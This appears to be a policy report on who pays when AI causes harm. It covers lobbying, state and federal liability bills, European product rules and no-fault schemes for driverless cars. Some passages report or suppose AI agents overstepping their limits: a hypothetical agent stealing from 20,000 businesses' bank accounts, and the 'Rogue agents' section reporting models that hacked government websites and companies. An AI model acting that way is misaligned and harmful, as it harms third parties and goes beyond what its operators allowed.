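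State attorneys general can already sue, mostly under consumer protection laws, and a group of them opened an investigation into OpenAI in June 2026. They could lose that power if Congress preempts state law. Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a letter from about 130 organisations, credits attorneys general, among others, with defeating an earlier attempt at preemption. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would give them a new claim to bring in federal court.

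Attorneys general have public budgets and investigators, and don't need a share of the damages to make a case worthwhile. They could therefore help victims whom private lawyers turn away. If the bookkeeping agent had cost 2,000 small firms $60,000 each, a state could bring one case over $120 million of losses.

### Most of the money isn't about liability

Tanglis and O'Grady counted 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI, self-driving vehicles or data centres in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the lobbyists' engagements, and unions, universities and advocacy groups accounted for the rest. The count includes anyone who mentioned AI even once, so it is a better measure of how many organisations are interested than of how hard they are lobbying.

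OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier (Project On Government Oversight, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

Election spending was larger. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a figure from the writer Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, that Stan reported two days after the November election. The $79 million excludes state races and unspent money, including just over $20 million held by Leading the Future. AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*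 (2026). White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) gives a combined total of $250 million for the crypto and AI industries, of which about $170 million was crypto's.

AI money has gone to both sides of the debate over regulation. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In a Democratic primary in New York, it spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, while Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Public First's spending contradicts a claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, that "all of the money" is on the side of no regulation.

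The industry then became cautious. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. In the most expensive of those races, in South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a losing Republican whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". The day before the election, Koltai (2026) described in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* advertisements that praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting "MAGA" and a Republican in Texas for being a "MAGA warrior". Voters learned nothing from these advertisements about AI or who should pay when it causes harm.

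Very little of this money can be tied to liability. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 clearly concerns liability, but Leading the Future's campaign for a national rulebook can be only partly linked to it, because a federal law might override state AI regulations without affecting ordinary tort claims. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) connects $20 million of lobbying by 11 technology companies and their trade groups to defeats in court, but the timing alone doesn't show that the defeats caused the spending. The companies also lobby over data centres and controls on advanced models, according to a *Financial Times* article summarised in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

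Almost everything the plaintiffs' bar lobbies for affects someone's ability to sue, whereas developers also lobby on other issues. Comparing the two sides' total lobbying budgets therefore overstates the developers' advantage on liability. A developer may also give up a liability demand to get something it values more, such as permission to build a data centre, while the lawyers have much less reason to trade.

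### Preferences by group

| Group | Prefers | Opposes | Could tolerate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safe harbour for catastrophes | Strict liability | Negligence under one federal standard | First stated, rest inferred |
| Anthropic | Transparency rules with liability intact | Broad safe harbour | Negligence | Opposition stated, rest inferred |
| Start-ups, open-weight developers and investors | Preemption of state AI laws | Strict liability | Negligence, damages caps | Leading the Future's stated aim, rest inferred; Bria AI backs product liability |
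| Deployers | Product liability for developers | Strict liability for deployers | Negligence they can insure against | Inferred |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Damages caps, preemption | Strict liability | Negligence | Inferred from its record on lawsuits |
| Plaintiffs' bar | Product liability alongside negligence | Preemption, safe harbours, caps, no-fault that bars suits | Add-on scheme | Mostly stated; no-fault and add-on inferred |
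| Insurers | Capped liability or fixed benefits, with compulsory cover | Immunity, unlimited strict liability | Negligence with AI exclusions | Inferred |
| Doctors and hospitals | Product liability for developers | Strict liability for care providers | Negligence with a cap | Inferred |
| Parents' and child-safety groups | Product liability | Preemption, immunity | A fund that leaves them free to sue | Support for product liability stated, rest inferred |
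| AI safety organisations | Product or strict liability, with compulsory insurance | Safe harbour for catastrophes | Negligence | Encode AI's support for product liability stated, rest inferred |
| Unions | Product claims on top of workers' compensation | Preemption of those claims | No-fault benefits for injuries at work | Inferred |
| State attorneys general | State law that they can enforce | Preemption | Federal product liability that they can also enforce | Opposition reported, rest inferred |

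## What have the fights over AI liability bills shown so far?

By December 2026, American legislators had argued for almost three years over bills about who should pay when AI causes harm, and Congress had not passed any of them. The states had passed several AI laws, but only a few help an injured person sue. The best-known ones make developers publish safety plans and pay fines to the state if they don't.

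### California drops liability and gets a law

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and required their developers to guard against disasters such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. Victims could not sue under the bill, but the attorney general could. In the final version, a developer whose first violation led to harm could owe damages plus a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to $20 million if that cost was $200 million.

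The bill also required developers to take reasonable care. That might have helped victims indirectly, because their lawyers in an ordinary negligence case could have cited the statute to argue that the developer owed the public a duty.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and many venture capitalists opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, and in August 2024 Wiener made some of them, including one that limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models regardless of how people used them.

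A year later Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish and follow safety plans and to report serious incidents, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Wiener had left out the earlier bill's duty of reasonable care and its damages after a disaster. Anthropic endorsed this bill.

SB 1047 may have failed for reasons other than its liability rules. It also contained other demanding rules, including one that developers must be able to shut their models down, and Newsom's stated objection was about which models the bill covered. Wiener dropped several of these provisions at once in the later bill, so comparing the two bills doesn't reveal which provision mattered most.

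### OpenAI and Anthropic fall out in Illinois

The safe harbour in Illinois's SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for the largest disasters, was fairly easy to qualify for. The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have let a developer write its own safety plan and redact parts of it. The developer could skip the paperwork for a new model if it expected no material difference from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a suitable plan would also count as compliant if it accepted the European Union's safety requirements or agreed to let a federal agency test its models. OpenAI had urged Newsom to accept the same two substitutes in California in August 2025.

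Suppose an AI agent breaks into bank accounts without any human involvement and takes $50,000 from each of 20,000 businesses, a total of $1 billion. Under the bill, a developer that had followed its plan and had not been reckless would owe nothing, assuming a court counted stolen money as property damage. The bill did not require the damage to come from a single incident, so a developer might have argued that separate thefts should be added together.

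In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Munis (2026) quoted two law professors who thought the Illinois bill required too little of developers. Anat Lior pointed out that the law typically holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind, and that it would be very hard to prove anyone had caused an AI disaster on purpose. Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

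Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and backed SB 3261, sponsored by Senator Mary Edly-Allen. SB 3261 would have required safety and child-protection plans from frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and chatbot companies with at least $25 million, according to the Illinois reporter Cutinello. Munis wrote that it would make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe distress. But the official summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* lists civil penalties but no right for families to sue, so "liable" may have meant fines paid to the state. Anthropic wanted to keep victims' existing claims, which does not mean it wanted to give them new ones.

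In May, OpenAI changed its position. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the state senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026). She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it supported a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the safe harbour for an endorsement. Her explanation is hard to accept in full, since the safe harbour was the bill's central provision and OpenAI had publicly praised the bill's approach in April. But whatever it preferred privately, OpenAI did not publicly support a safe harbour for catastrophes by the end of the session.

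The Illinois Senate extended the deadline for SB 3444 three times, then returned the bill to the Assignments Committee on May 22 without a floor vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). SB 3261 faced the same deadline and was still in the senate a week earlier (FastDemocracy, *SB 3261*, 2026).

The two companies eventually supported a third bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. It resembles the California and New York laws but adds an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just large enough for the law to cover, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue.

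SB 315 could still affect private lawsuits. The auditor must explain each way the developer has broken the law, and the developer must publish a redacted report and keep the original for the life of the model plus five years. In a negligence case, an injured person's lawyer could ask a judge to order the developer to hand over the original. A developer's failure to follow its own safety plan would be useful evidence of carelessness.

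The rest of the industry fought harder than OpenAI and Anthropic did. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes a fierce technology lobby in Illinois that did not include either company. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of heavy influence from the industry. Developers' support therefore probably helped Illinois keep its audit. Pritzker also had to be willing to defy the Trump administration, which strongly opposed state AI laws.

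### Letting chatbot users sue

Children's safety is the main area in which a state has given AI users a new right to sue. California's SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, covers "companion" chatbots designed to hold humanlike conversations and keep up a relationship with the user. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. When they know a user is a child, they must also remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. Someone hurt by a violation can sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation, plus lawyer's fees.

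Those last two provisions make small cases worth bringing. If a company failed to give the reminders to 10,000 children and each could prove some injury, the minimum damages would total $10 million, even if nobody could put a price on the harm. The plumbing-supply firm knows exactly how much it lost, but it has no similar provisions to rely on and would have to pay its lawyer out of any damages it recovered.

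Companies influenced the details of SB 243. After late amendments, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media withdrew its support. The final definition of a companion chatbot leaves out customer-service bots, many video-game characters and some voice assistants. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children chatbots that could foreseeably harm them in ways listed in the bill. He thought companies might respond by banning children from using their chatbots altogether.

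The same pattern appeared in other states in 2026. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies were trying to write chatbot rules that exempted some of their main products. This fits Peltzman's account of regulation better than Stigler's, because the companies could not stop legislators from responding to children's deaths and tried instead to limit which products the rules covered.

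California also passed a small law, AB 316, that applies to every kind of AI harm. It prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Neither the bookkeeping company nor the developer could therefore blame the agent, though the supply firm could still lose for other reasons, such as failing to prove that anybody was careless.

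### Proposals for strict liability

Strict liability has had less success than these narrower measures. A New Jersey bill proposes it for AI. Munis reports that Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would put more liability on developers. At a US Senate hearing in September 2026, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, though he also praised the flexibility of existing tort law.

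Safety organisations have drafted a less drastic alternative. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published a model bill that treats an AI developer as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. A court would still have to find the model defective before holding the developer liable. The bill would also cancel contract terms that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses. In the earlier example, such a term meant the bookkeeping company could recover only $4,800 of a $60,000 judgment from its developer. Without the term, if a court found the developer 70% responsible, the company could expect the developer to bear $42,000.

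### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, has some of the same features. Its text has separate sections on developer liability, deployer liability and "unconscionable" limits on liability. The bill would let developers be sued for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product, and under strict liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A deployer sued by a victim could ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was available and able to pay.

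The bill would be a real improvement for the supply firm because its provisions on developers and deployers cover harm to businesses as well as consumers. If the developer was rich, the bookkeeping company could probably leave the case, and the firm would sue the developer directly. But if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the firm would want the bookkeeping company to remain a defendant.

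The AI LEAD Act's supporters include a developer, trial lawyers, parents and safety campaigners. The Center for Humane Technology endorsed it in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*, soon after parents testified about children who had died. The bill contains a formal finding that several teenagers died after an AI chatbot exploited them, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. It would displace state law only where the two conflict, as Leake & Andersson explain, so trial lawyers would keep most of their existing claims.

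The coalition is broad, but it has not managed to get the bill passed in 14 months. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 expires, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

The RISE Act of 2025, a bill on the opposite side, has not become law either. It would protect developers from lawsuits over errors that occur when a professional, such as a doctor, uses AI to serve a client. According to a copy on congress.wiki, the developer would have to publish information about the system's limits, and the protection would not cover recklessness. If a doctor relied on a faulty AI diagnosis, the patient might then be able to sue only the doctor, which helps explain why doctors might prefer the AI LEAD Act.

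### Would preemption stop ordinary lawsuits?

Congress has spent more time on displacing state AI laws than on creating liability. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The vote is strong evidence that senators oppose preempting state laws without federal rules to replace them, although some may have joined the majority only because the moratorium was already going to lose.

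In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered states federal rules for large AI developers in return for limits on their own laws. For three years, the bill would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Large developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report incidents and accept audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). They could owe up to $1 million a day for violations.

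Under that wording, most tort claims would probably survive. Negligence law applies to everyone, so it does not specifically regulate AI development. The supply firm's claim against the bookkeeping company would be the most likely to survive, because it concerns how that company used the agent.

Its claim against the developer might be less safe. The developer could argue that a verdict condemning the way it trained the model regulates AI development just as a statute would. The Supreme Court accepted a related argument about medical devices in 2008, when it held that a federal law barring certain state "requirements" also barred many injury suits, because tort duties can be requirements. The word "specifically" in the AI draft weakens the developer's argument. A state statute imposing strict liability only on AI developers would be easier to attack than ordinary negligence law, though its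 defenders could say it regulates the harm rather than the development. An explicit clause preserving tort claims would reduce the risk for victims.

The draft had Democratic and Republican co-authors, but the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission rejected it, saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Tech Policy Press, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Their opposition came within hours of the draft's release (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The group Americans for Responsible Innovation had already started running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. Some companies also disliked the draft, and many observers expected it to fail in committee or on the House floor (ArentFox Schiff, *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*). The White House was sceptical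 of strict requirements on companies (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026).

Other drafts would trade preemption for liability more directly. Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a 2026 proposal that would create broad new liability for developers and deployers while overriding state AI regulation. The proposal also includes rules on children's online safety and digital imitations of real people. These additions could attract more supporters, but each also brings its own opponents.

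In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a narrower bill on the most advanced models. It would override state AI laws and require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. Stan reported that the bill would also let the government block the release of an unsafe model and let the developer challenge that decision in federal court.

The draft used the language of negligence, but it might have done little for victims. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The developer would then owe the duty to a regulator, and a later secretary could choose not to demand that proof. Burke found that American reformers often prefer lawsuits because they fear that officials won't enforce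 the law. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, so victims might still have gained a right to enforce the duty in court.

### Rogue agents change the argument

By autumn 2026, AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their advanced models hacked government websites or other companies. Supporters of liability could now point to a new kind of victim, one who had no contract with the developer and often did not know the model existed.

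Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed civil and criminal liability for these attacks (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Hawley compared an AI system to any other product that a company makes recklessly.

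Recklessness means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. SB 3444 would have used this standard to limit victims' existing claims after a catastrophe, while Hawley wanted to use it in a new claim for victims.

Hawley met resistance from his own party. At his hearing on September 30, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst emphasised competition with China. A day earlier, technology executives had signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". OpenAI's Sam Altman declined Hawley's invitation to testify, though the company said it had met with members of Congress dozens of times in recent weeks and wanted federal safety legislation.

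*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. The administration was not asking for immunity. This position is unusual for Republicans, who have generally supported limits on injury lawsuits. It also makes a broad safe harbour harder to justify, since the administration can't easily tell the public to rely on lawsuits and then abolish them. But legal experts told Eastland that existing law might be too weak, and that courts had few precedents on whether the developer or the user should pay.

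Trahan then tried to resolve part of that uncertainty by publishing a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, on October 7. Her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, presented the bill as a way to hold developers accountable for harm their agents cause. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would make it easier for third parties to sue. An obvious example would be a hospital whose computers a rogue agent had shut down. The supply firm might also qualify, since it dealt with the bookkeeping company and never with the developer.

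The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own plan for catastrophic AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. So Democrats had not agreed on one shared proposal a month before they won control of Congress.

### What the Democrats' victory changes

From January 2027, Democrats can decide which AI bills get a hearing and can make executives testify under oath. Trahan plans to pursue liability legislation again, her deputy chief of staff told Reuters. But Chuck Schumer, the next Senate majority leader, named the effect of data centres on electricity bills as one of his priorities, so Congress may put off liability legislation to deal first with a problem that affects more voters.

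Most bills also need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so a party with 51 seats would have to win over nine senators from the other party. Overriding a Trump veto would require 16. Hawley might be one of them, but the other Republicans at his hearing gave Democrats little reason for optimism.

The victory helps opponents of preemption more than supporters of new federal liability, because a Democratic committee chair needs no Republican support to stop a bill that would override state law. Congress is now less likely to weaken state tort law, but new federal liability may not be much more likely.

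Democrats could attach a liability provision to a bill that Congress has to pass every year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, mentioned this option and thought AI legislation had a better chance than most people expected, particularly after a crisis. Congress did something similar in 1986, when it combined vaccine compensation with a drug export provision that the Reagan administration wanted. In 2027, Democrats might offer preemption, which Trump wants, in return for a right to sue.

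### Europe made software a product

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, while American judges still disagree about whether software is one. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A victim must still prove that the product was defective and caused the harm.

Because it is difficult to see inside a trained model, the directive also lets a judge order a company to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The judge can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the claim is likely to be right. The company may then try to prove otherwise.

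A European parent in Megan Garcia's position would therefore not have to argue that a chatbot app is a product. The supply firm would get no compensation, because the directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses. It also exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, which addresses the problem of developers who have no customers to charge.

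The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims with ordinary fault-based claims. In some cases, it would have let a judge presume that a company's carelessness caused what its AI did. Business groups said the product rules made the proposal unnecessary, while consumer organisations thought it did too little for victims. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for it, said the decision would benefit only large technology companies.

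The Product Liability Directive had an advantage because it updated a strict liability rule that European countries had used since the 1980s. Legislators only had to extend it to software. The AI Liability Directive would have required governments to change their separate national rules on fault. Path dependence may therefore explain the different outcomes just as well as lobbying does.

Europe also has no close equivalent of the American plaintiffs' bar. Many European countries restrict contingency fees, and the loser usually pays both sides' legal costs. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of winning €100,000, and each side spends €15,000 on lawyers. An American paying a one-third contingency fee would gain about €20,000 on average and owe her lawyer nothing if she lost. A European who had to pay both sides' costs if she lost would gain €9,000 on average, but with a 70% chance of losing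 €30,000. Unless she had legal expenses insurance, she might reasonably decide not to sue.

The same liability rule therefore costs companies less in Europe, where fewer people will bring claims under it. Judges rather than juries set awards there, and public health systems pay many of the medical bills. Companies lobbied against parts of the new product rules, but they had less reason to fight them than they would in the United States. Consumer organisations, which don't earn a share of each award, did much of the lobbying for victims.

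### What a dozen bills can support

| Measure | Effect on liability | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Damages and penalties the state could seek | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Fines only | Law |
| California SB 243 | New right to sue over companion chatbots | Law |
| California AB 316 | No defence that the AI acted autonomously | Law |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Safe harbour for catastrophes | Stalled in committee |
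| Illinois SB 315 | Fines, with audits | Law |
| RISE Act | Immunity for errors when professionals use AI | Not passed |
| AI LEAD Act | Product liability | Not passed |
| Great American AI Act | Fines, with preemption of some state laws | Not passed |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Duty to prevent catastrophes, with preemption | Not passed |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Liability for reckless design or use | Not passed |
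| CLAIM Act | Easier suits by third parties | Not passed |

None of the laws in the table broadly protects developers from lawsuits or makes them generally liable for harm. That fits what we would expect from veto points.

Most bills fail even when nobody organises against them. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and Leake & Andersson count about 100 measures that became law. If each bill has a one in ten chance of passing, two bills protecting developers would both fail 81% of the time without any special opposition. So the failure of SB 3444 and the RISE Act is, by itself, little evidence that organised opposition defeated them.

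OpenAI's retreat is better evidence. Although it had plenty of lobbyists, the company publicly gave up a safe harbour within weeks of the controversy starting, then endorsed a stricter bill. A narrow benefit for one industry is easiest to win when nobody notices it, and Anthropic had drawn attention to this one. Trial lawyers would presumably have opposed it too, but the most publicized opponent was another developer. Disagreements among insurers similarly weakened their side in California's no-fault fights.

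Democrats governed California, Illinois and New York throughout these fights, so the results may not generalise to Republican states. Texas, where Republicans govern, passed an AI law in 2025 that only the attorney general can enforce and that gives companies a defence if they follow a recognised federal risk-management framework. The law leaves injury claims under ordinary tort law in place, so it gives companies much weaker protection than SB 3444. If a Republican state passed a safe harbour as broad as the one OpenAI disowned, that would suggest the Illinois result was due to Democratic control rather than anything specific to AI.

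## What do self-driving cars show about the next fight?

Courts have few precedents for chatbots and rogue AI agents, but they have dealt with car crashes for more than a century. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and their crashes bring a new kind of defendant into a familiar kind of injury case. The taxis also affect many of the groups that fought over no-fault car insurance.

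### A crash without a driver

Suppose a car turns left across the path of an oncoming motorist and breaks her leg. If a person was driving, she claims from his insurer and has to show that he turned carelessly, which an adjuster can often judge from the police report. If a computer was driving, she claims from the company that operates the car or the one that made its driving system, and in most states she must show that the company was careless or the system was defective.

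Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, expect product liability claims over driverless crashes to become needlessly expensive. A reasonable alternative design is hard to identify when the software learns from road data and its maker keeps revising it. Expert witnesses could cost more than the damages for a broken leg. A court could avoid much of this expense by asking whether a careful human would have made the same turn. That helps explain why the trial lawyers' association objects to treating every driverless crash as a product case.

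People with severe injuries may still be better off. A woman with $600,000 of losses would rather have a claim against Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, than against a motorist with $50,000 of insurance.

Her lawyer has more reason to worry. In some forecasts that Abraham and Rabin cite, automation prevents 80% to 90% of crashes. If car accidents still produce three quarters of injury lawyers' fees, losing 80% of that work would cut their income by 60%. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, calls the industry that profits from crashes the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Injury lawyers do have a financial motive to resist, but unions have also resisted driverless vehicles, and lawyers have usually fought for the right to sue over new products rather than to ban them.

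Car insurers could lose business too, since fewer crashes mean lower premiums and a company with thousands of taxis can insure itself. Carmakers now pay for only a small share of crash injuries and could end up paying for most of them, though they can add the cost to the price of the car. A fleet operator takes on a risk that drivers' insurers used to carry, but it no longer pays drivers.

### Do existing no-fault laws help?

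State no-fault laws help most with small claims, where proving fault costs too much. In New York, the motorist with the broken leg would collect her medical costs and most of her lost wages from her own insurer, up to a limit, and nobody would have to examine the software. In California, she would depend on her health insurance and savings until the company settled or she won in court.

If she had instead hurt her back and recovered after four months, New York's tightened threshold would probably stop her from suing the taxi's owner for pain and suffering. The threshold limits negligence suits against the owners and drivers of insured vehicles, so she could still bring a product claim against the manufacturer. But few lawyers would take a software case for a back injury that healed in four months.

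Unless a crash victim's insurer can recover what it pays from a self-driving taxi company, other motorists bear the cost through their premiums. Abraham and Rabin argue that this gives manufacturers too little reason to prevent crashes, because passengers' and motorists' own premiums affect how a company designs its cars only indirectly, if at all.

### A fund that manufacturers pay for

Abraham and Rabin instead want a federal no-fault scheme, which they call manufacturer enterprise responsibility. It would start when a quarter of registered vehicles could drive themselves without a person ready to take over. Passengers, pedestrians and cyclists hurt by the operation of such a vehicle would claim from a national fund without proving a defect. In return, they could not sue the manufacturer or its suppliers for ordinary damages, even if the brakes had failed.

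The injured person would send a claim to the vehicle's insurer, which would earn a commission for passing it to the fund. If the fund refused to pay, an administrative judge would review the claim, using only the documents where possible. A federal court could overturn the result only if it was arbitrary or contrary to law.

| Loss | Most the fund would pay |
|---|---|
| Medical care | No limit, apart from small charges to the patient |
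| Lost wages | $1 million, rising with inflation |
| Pain and suffering from lasting injuries | $500,000, according to a schedule |
| Death | $1 million |
| Damaged property | Nothing |

A teacher earning $60,000 a year would reach the limit on the wage benefit in almost 17 years, but a surgeon earning $400,000 would reach it in two and a half. Abraham and Rabin would let buyers pay extra for more coverage. They defend the limit partly because a higher one would make low earners subsidise high earners, since everyone pays for the fund through the price of a car.

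At first, manufacturers would pay into the fund according to their market share. Once there was enough data, each would pay according to how often its vehicles hurt people and how badly. A company could then reduce its levy by preventing crashes, including those no court would have blamed on it. Victims could still seek punitive damages where state law allowed them, and could sue outsiders, such as a hacker who had taken control of the car.

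Crashes between automated and ordinary cars are the hardest cases, and at first they would be common. If a quarter of cars were automated and cars collided at random, 6% of two-car crashes would involve two automated cars, 38% one of each, and 56% two ordinary cars. Abraham and Rabin consider three ways to treat the ordinary car's occupants but don't firmly choose one: leave them to sue in tort, give them access to the fund, or require the car's owner to buy no-fault cover.

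Giving people in ordinary cars access to the fund would give manufacturers the most reason to prevent collisions with those cars. But a drunk driver who hit an automated car could then get compensation from its manufacturer. Abraham and Rabin call this "a powerful concern" and suggest excluding the worst cases. It would probably also be a serious political problem, because Californians had already rejected no-fault after advertisements about bad drivers escaping responsibility.

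### Would the fund arrive too late?

In *Commuting to Mars*, a reply to the proposal, the law professor Ryan Calo (2019) doubted that most people would keep owning cars and expected fleets to replace private ownership. He also thought a single federal rule would stop states from experimenting. Workers' compensation, the model for the fund, was itself a set of state laws.

In *The Future is Almost Here* (2019), Abraham and Rabin answered that doing nothing is also a choice, because it leaves product liability in place. They would charge the levy to Google or Uber if those companies turned out to be responsible, and they intended the 25% trigger to allow time to find out.

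That is a good answer on who should pay, but fleets make a trigger based on vehicles less sensible. Suppose a driverless taxi covers 60,000 miles a year and a private car 12,000. If 10% of vehicles were driverless taxis, they would do 36% of the driving, and the scheme would still not have started. A trigger based on miles would avoid this.

Other scholars would change the scope of the scheme or keep tort law. A proposal published by the Cato Institute would make automakers responsible for crashes involving any car, with or without a human driver. That would solve the problem of mixed crashes, but it would also threaten all the lawyers' car-crash work at once. Mark Geistfeld proposed a safe harbour from design-defect claims for a manufacturer whose car tested at least twice as safe as ordinary ones, provided it warned buyers of the remaining risks. Abraham and Rabin thought this standard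 was too lenient, since a chainsaw guard can be defective even if the saw is twice as safe as one with no guard.

Calo also asked why cars should have a fund when surgical robots and delivery drones raise the same problems of proof. Abraham and Rabin replied that Americans almost always deal with one such problem at a time, as they did with workplace accidents and vaccines. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes a fund for AI in general, financed at least partly by the industry. The fund would pay when a lawsuit was hopeless or too expensive. It would leave existing liability largely in place, which makes it closer to an add-on scheme that lawyers would have less reason to fight.

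They hope that manufacturers and consumers will strike a bargain like the one between employers and workers. But crash victims still have no organization like the workers' unions. Waiting for the trigger could also give manufacturers time to build a lobby strong enough to defeat the levy, as in Callander's account of policymakers racing an industry.

### Britain makes the insurer pay first

Britain started work on liability rules before it had driverless cars to regulate. In 2016 the government proposed adding product liability cover to compulsory car insurance and letting courts decide whether the driver or manufacturer was responsible. The ABI, the British insurers' association, argued that a separate product liability policy would be too complicated and might leave victims without enough cover. Law firms pointed out that product liability claims expire ten years after a product goes on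 sale, but cars older than that still crash.

The Department for Transport's *Pathway to driverless cars* (2017) reports that 90 organisations responded to the government's consultation, including 16 insurance bodies and 14 law firms but only five manufacturers. The government then switched to a single-insurer model. In Insurance Post's *Industry welcomes government's position on driverless cars*, an ABI adviser welcomed the government's adoption of "the insurance industry's proposals".

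Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer must compensate anyone injured when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. That includes the person in the driving seat, unless the accident was entirely their fault for switching on the system when they shouldn't have. The insurer can refuse to pay an insured person who tampered with the software or failed to install an update they should have known was essential for safety. Victims receive less compensation if they were partly to blame.

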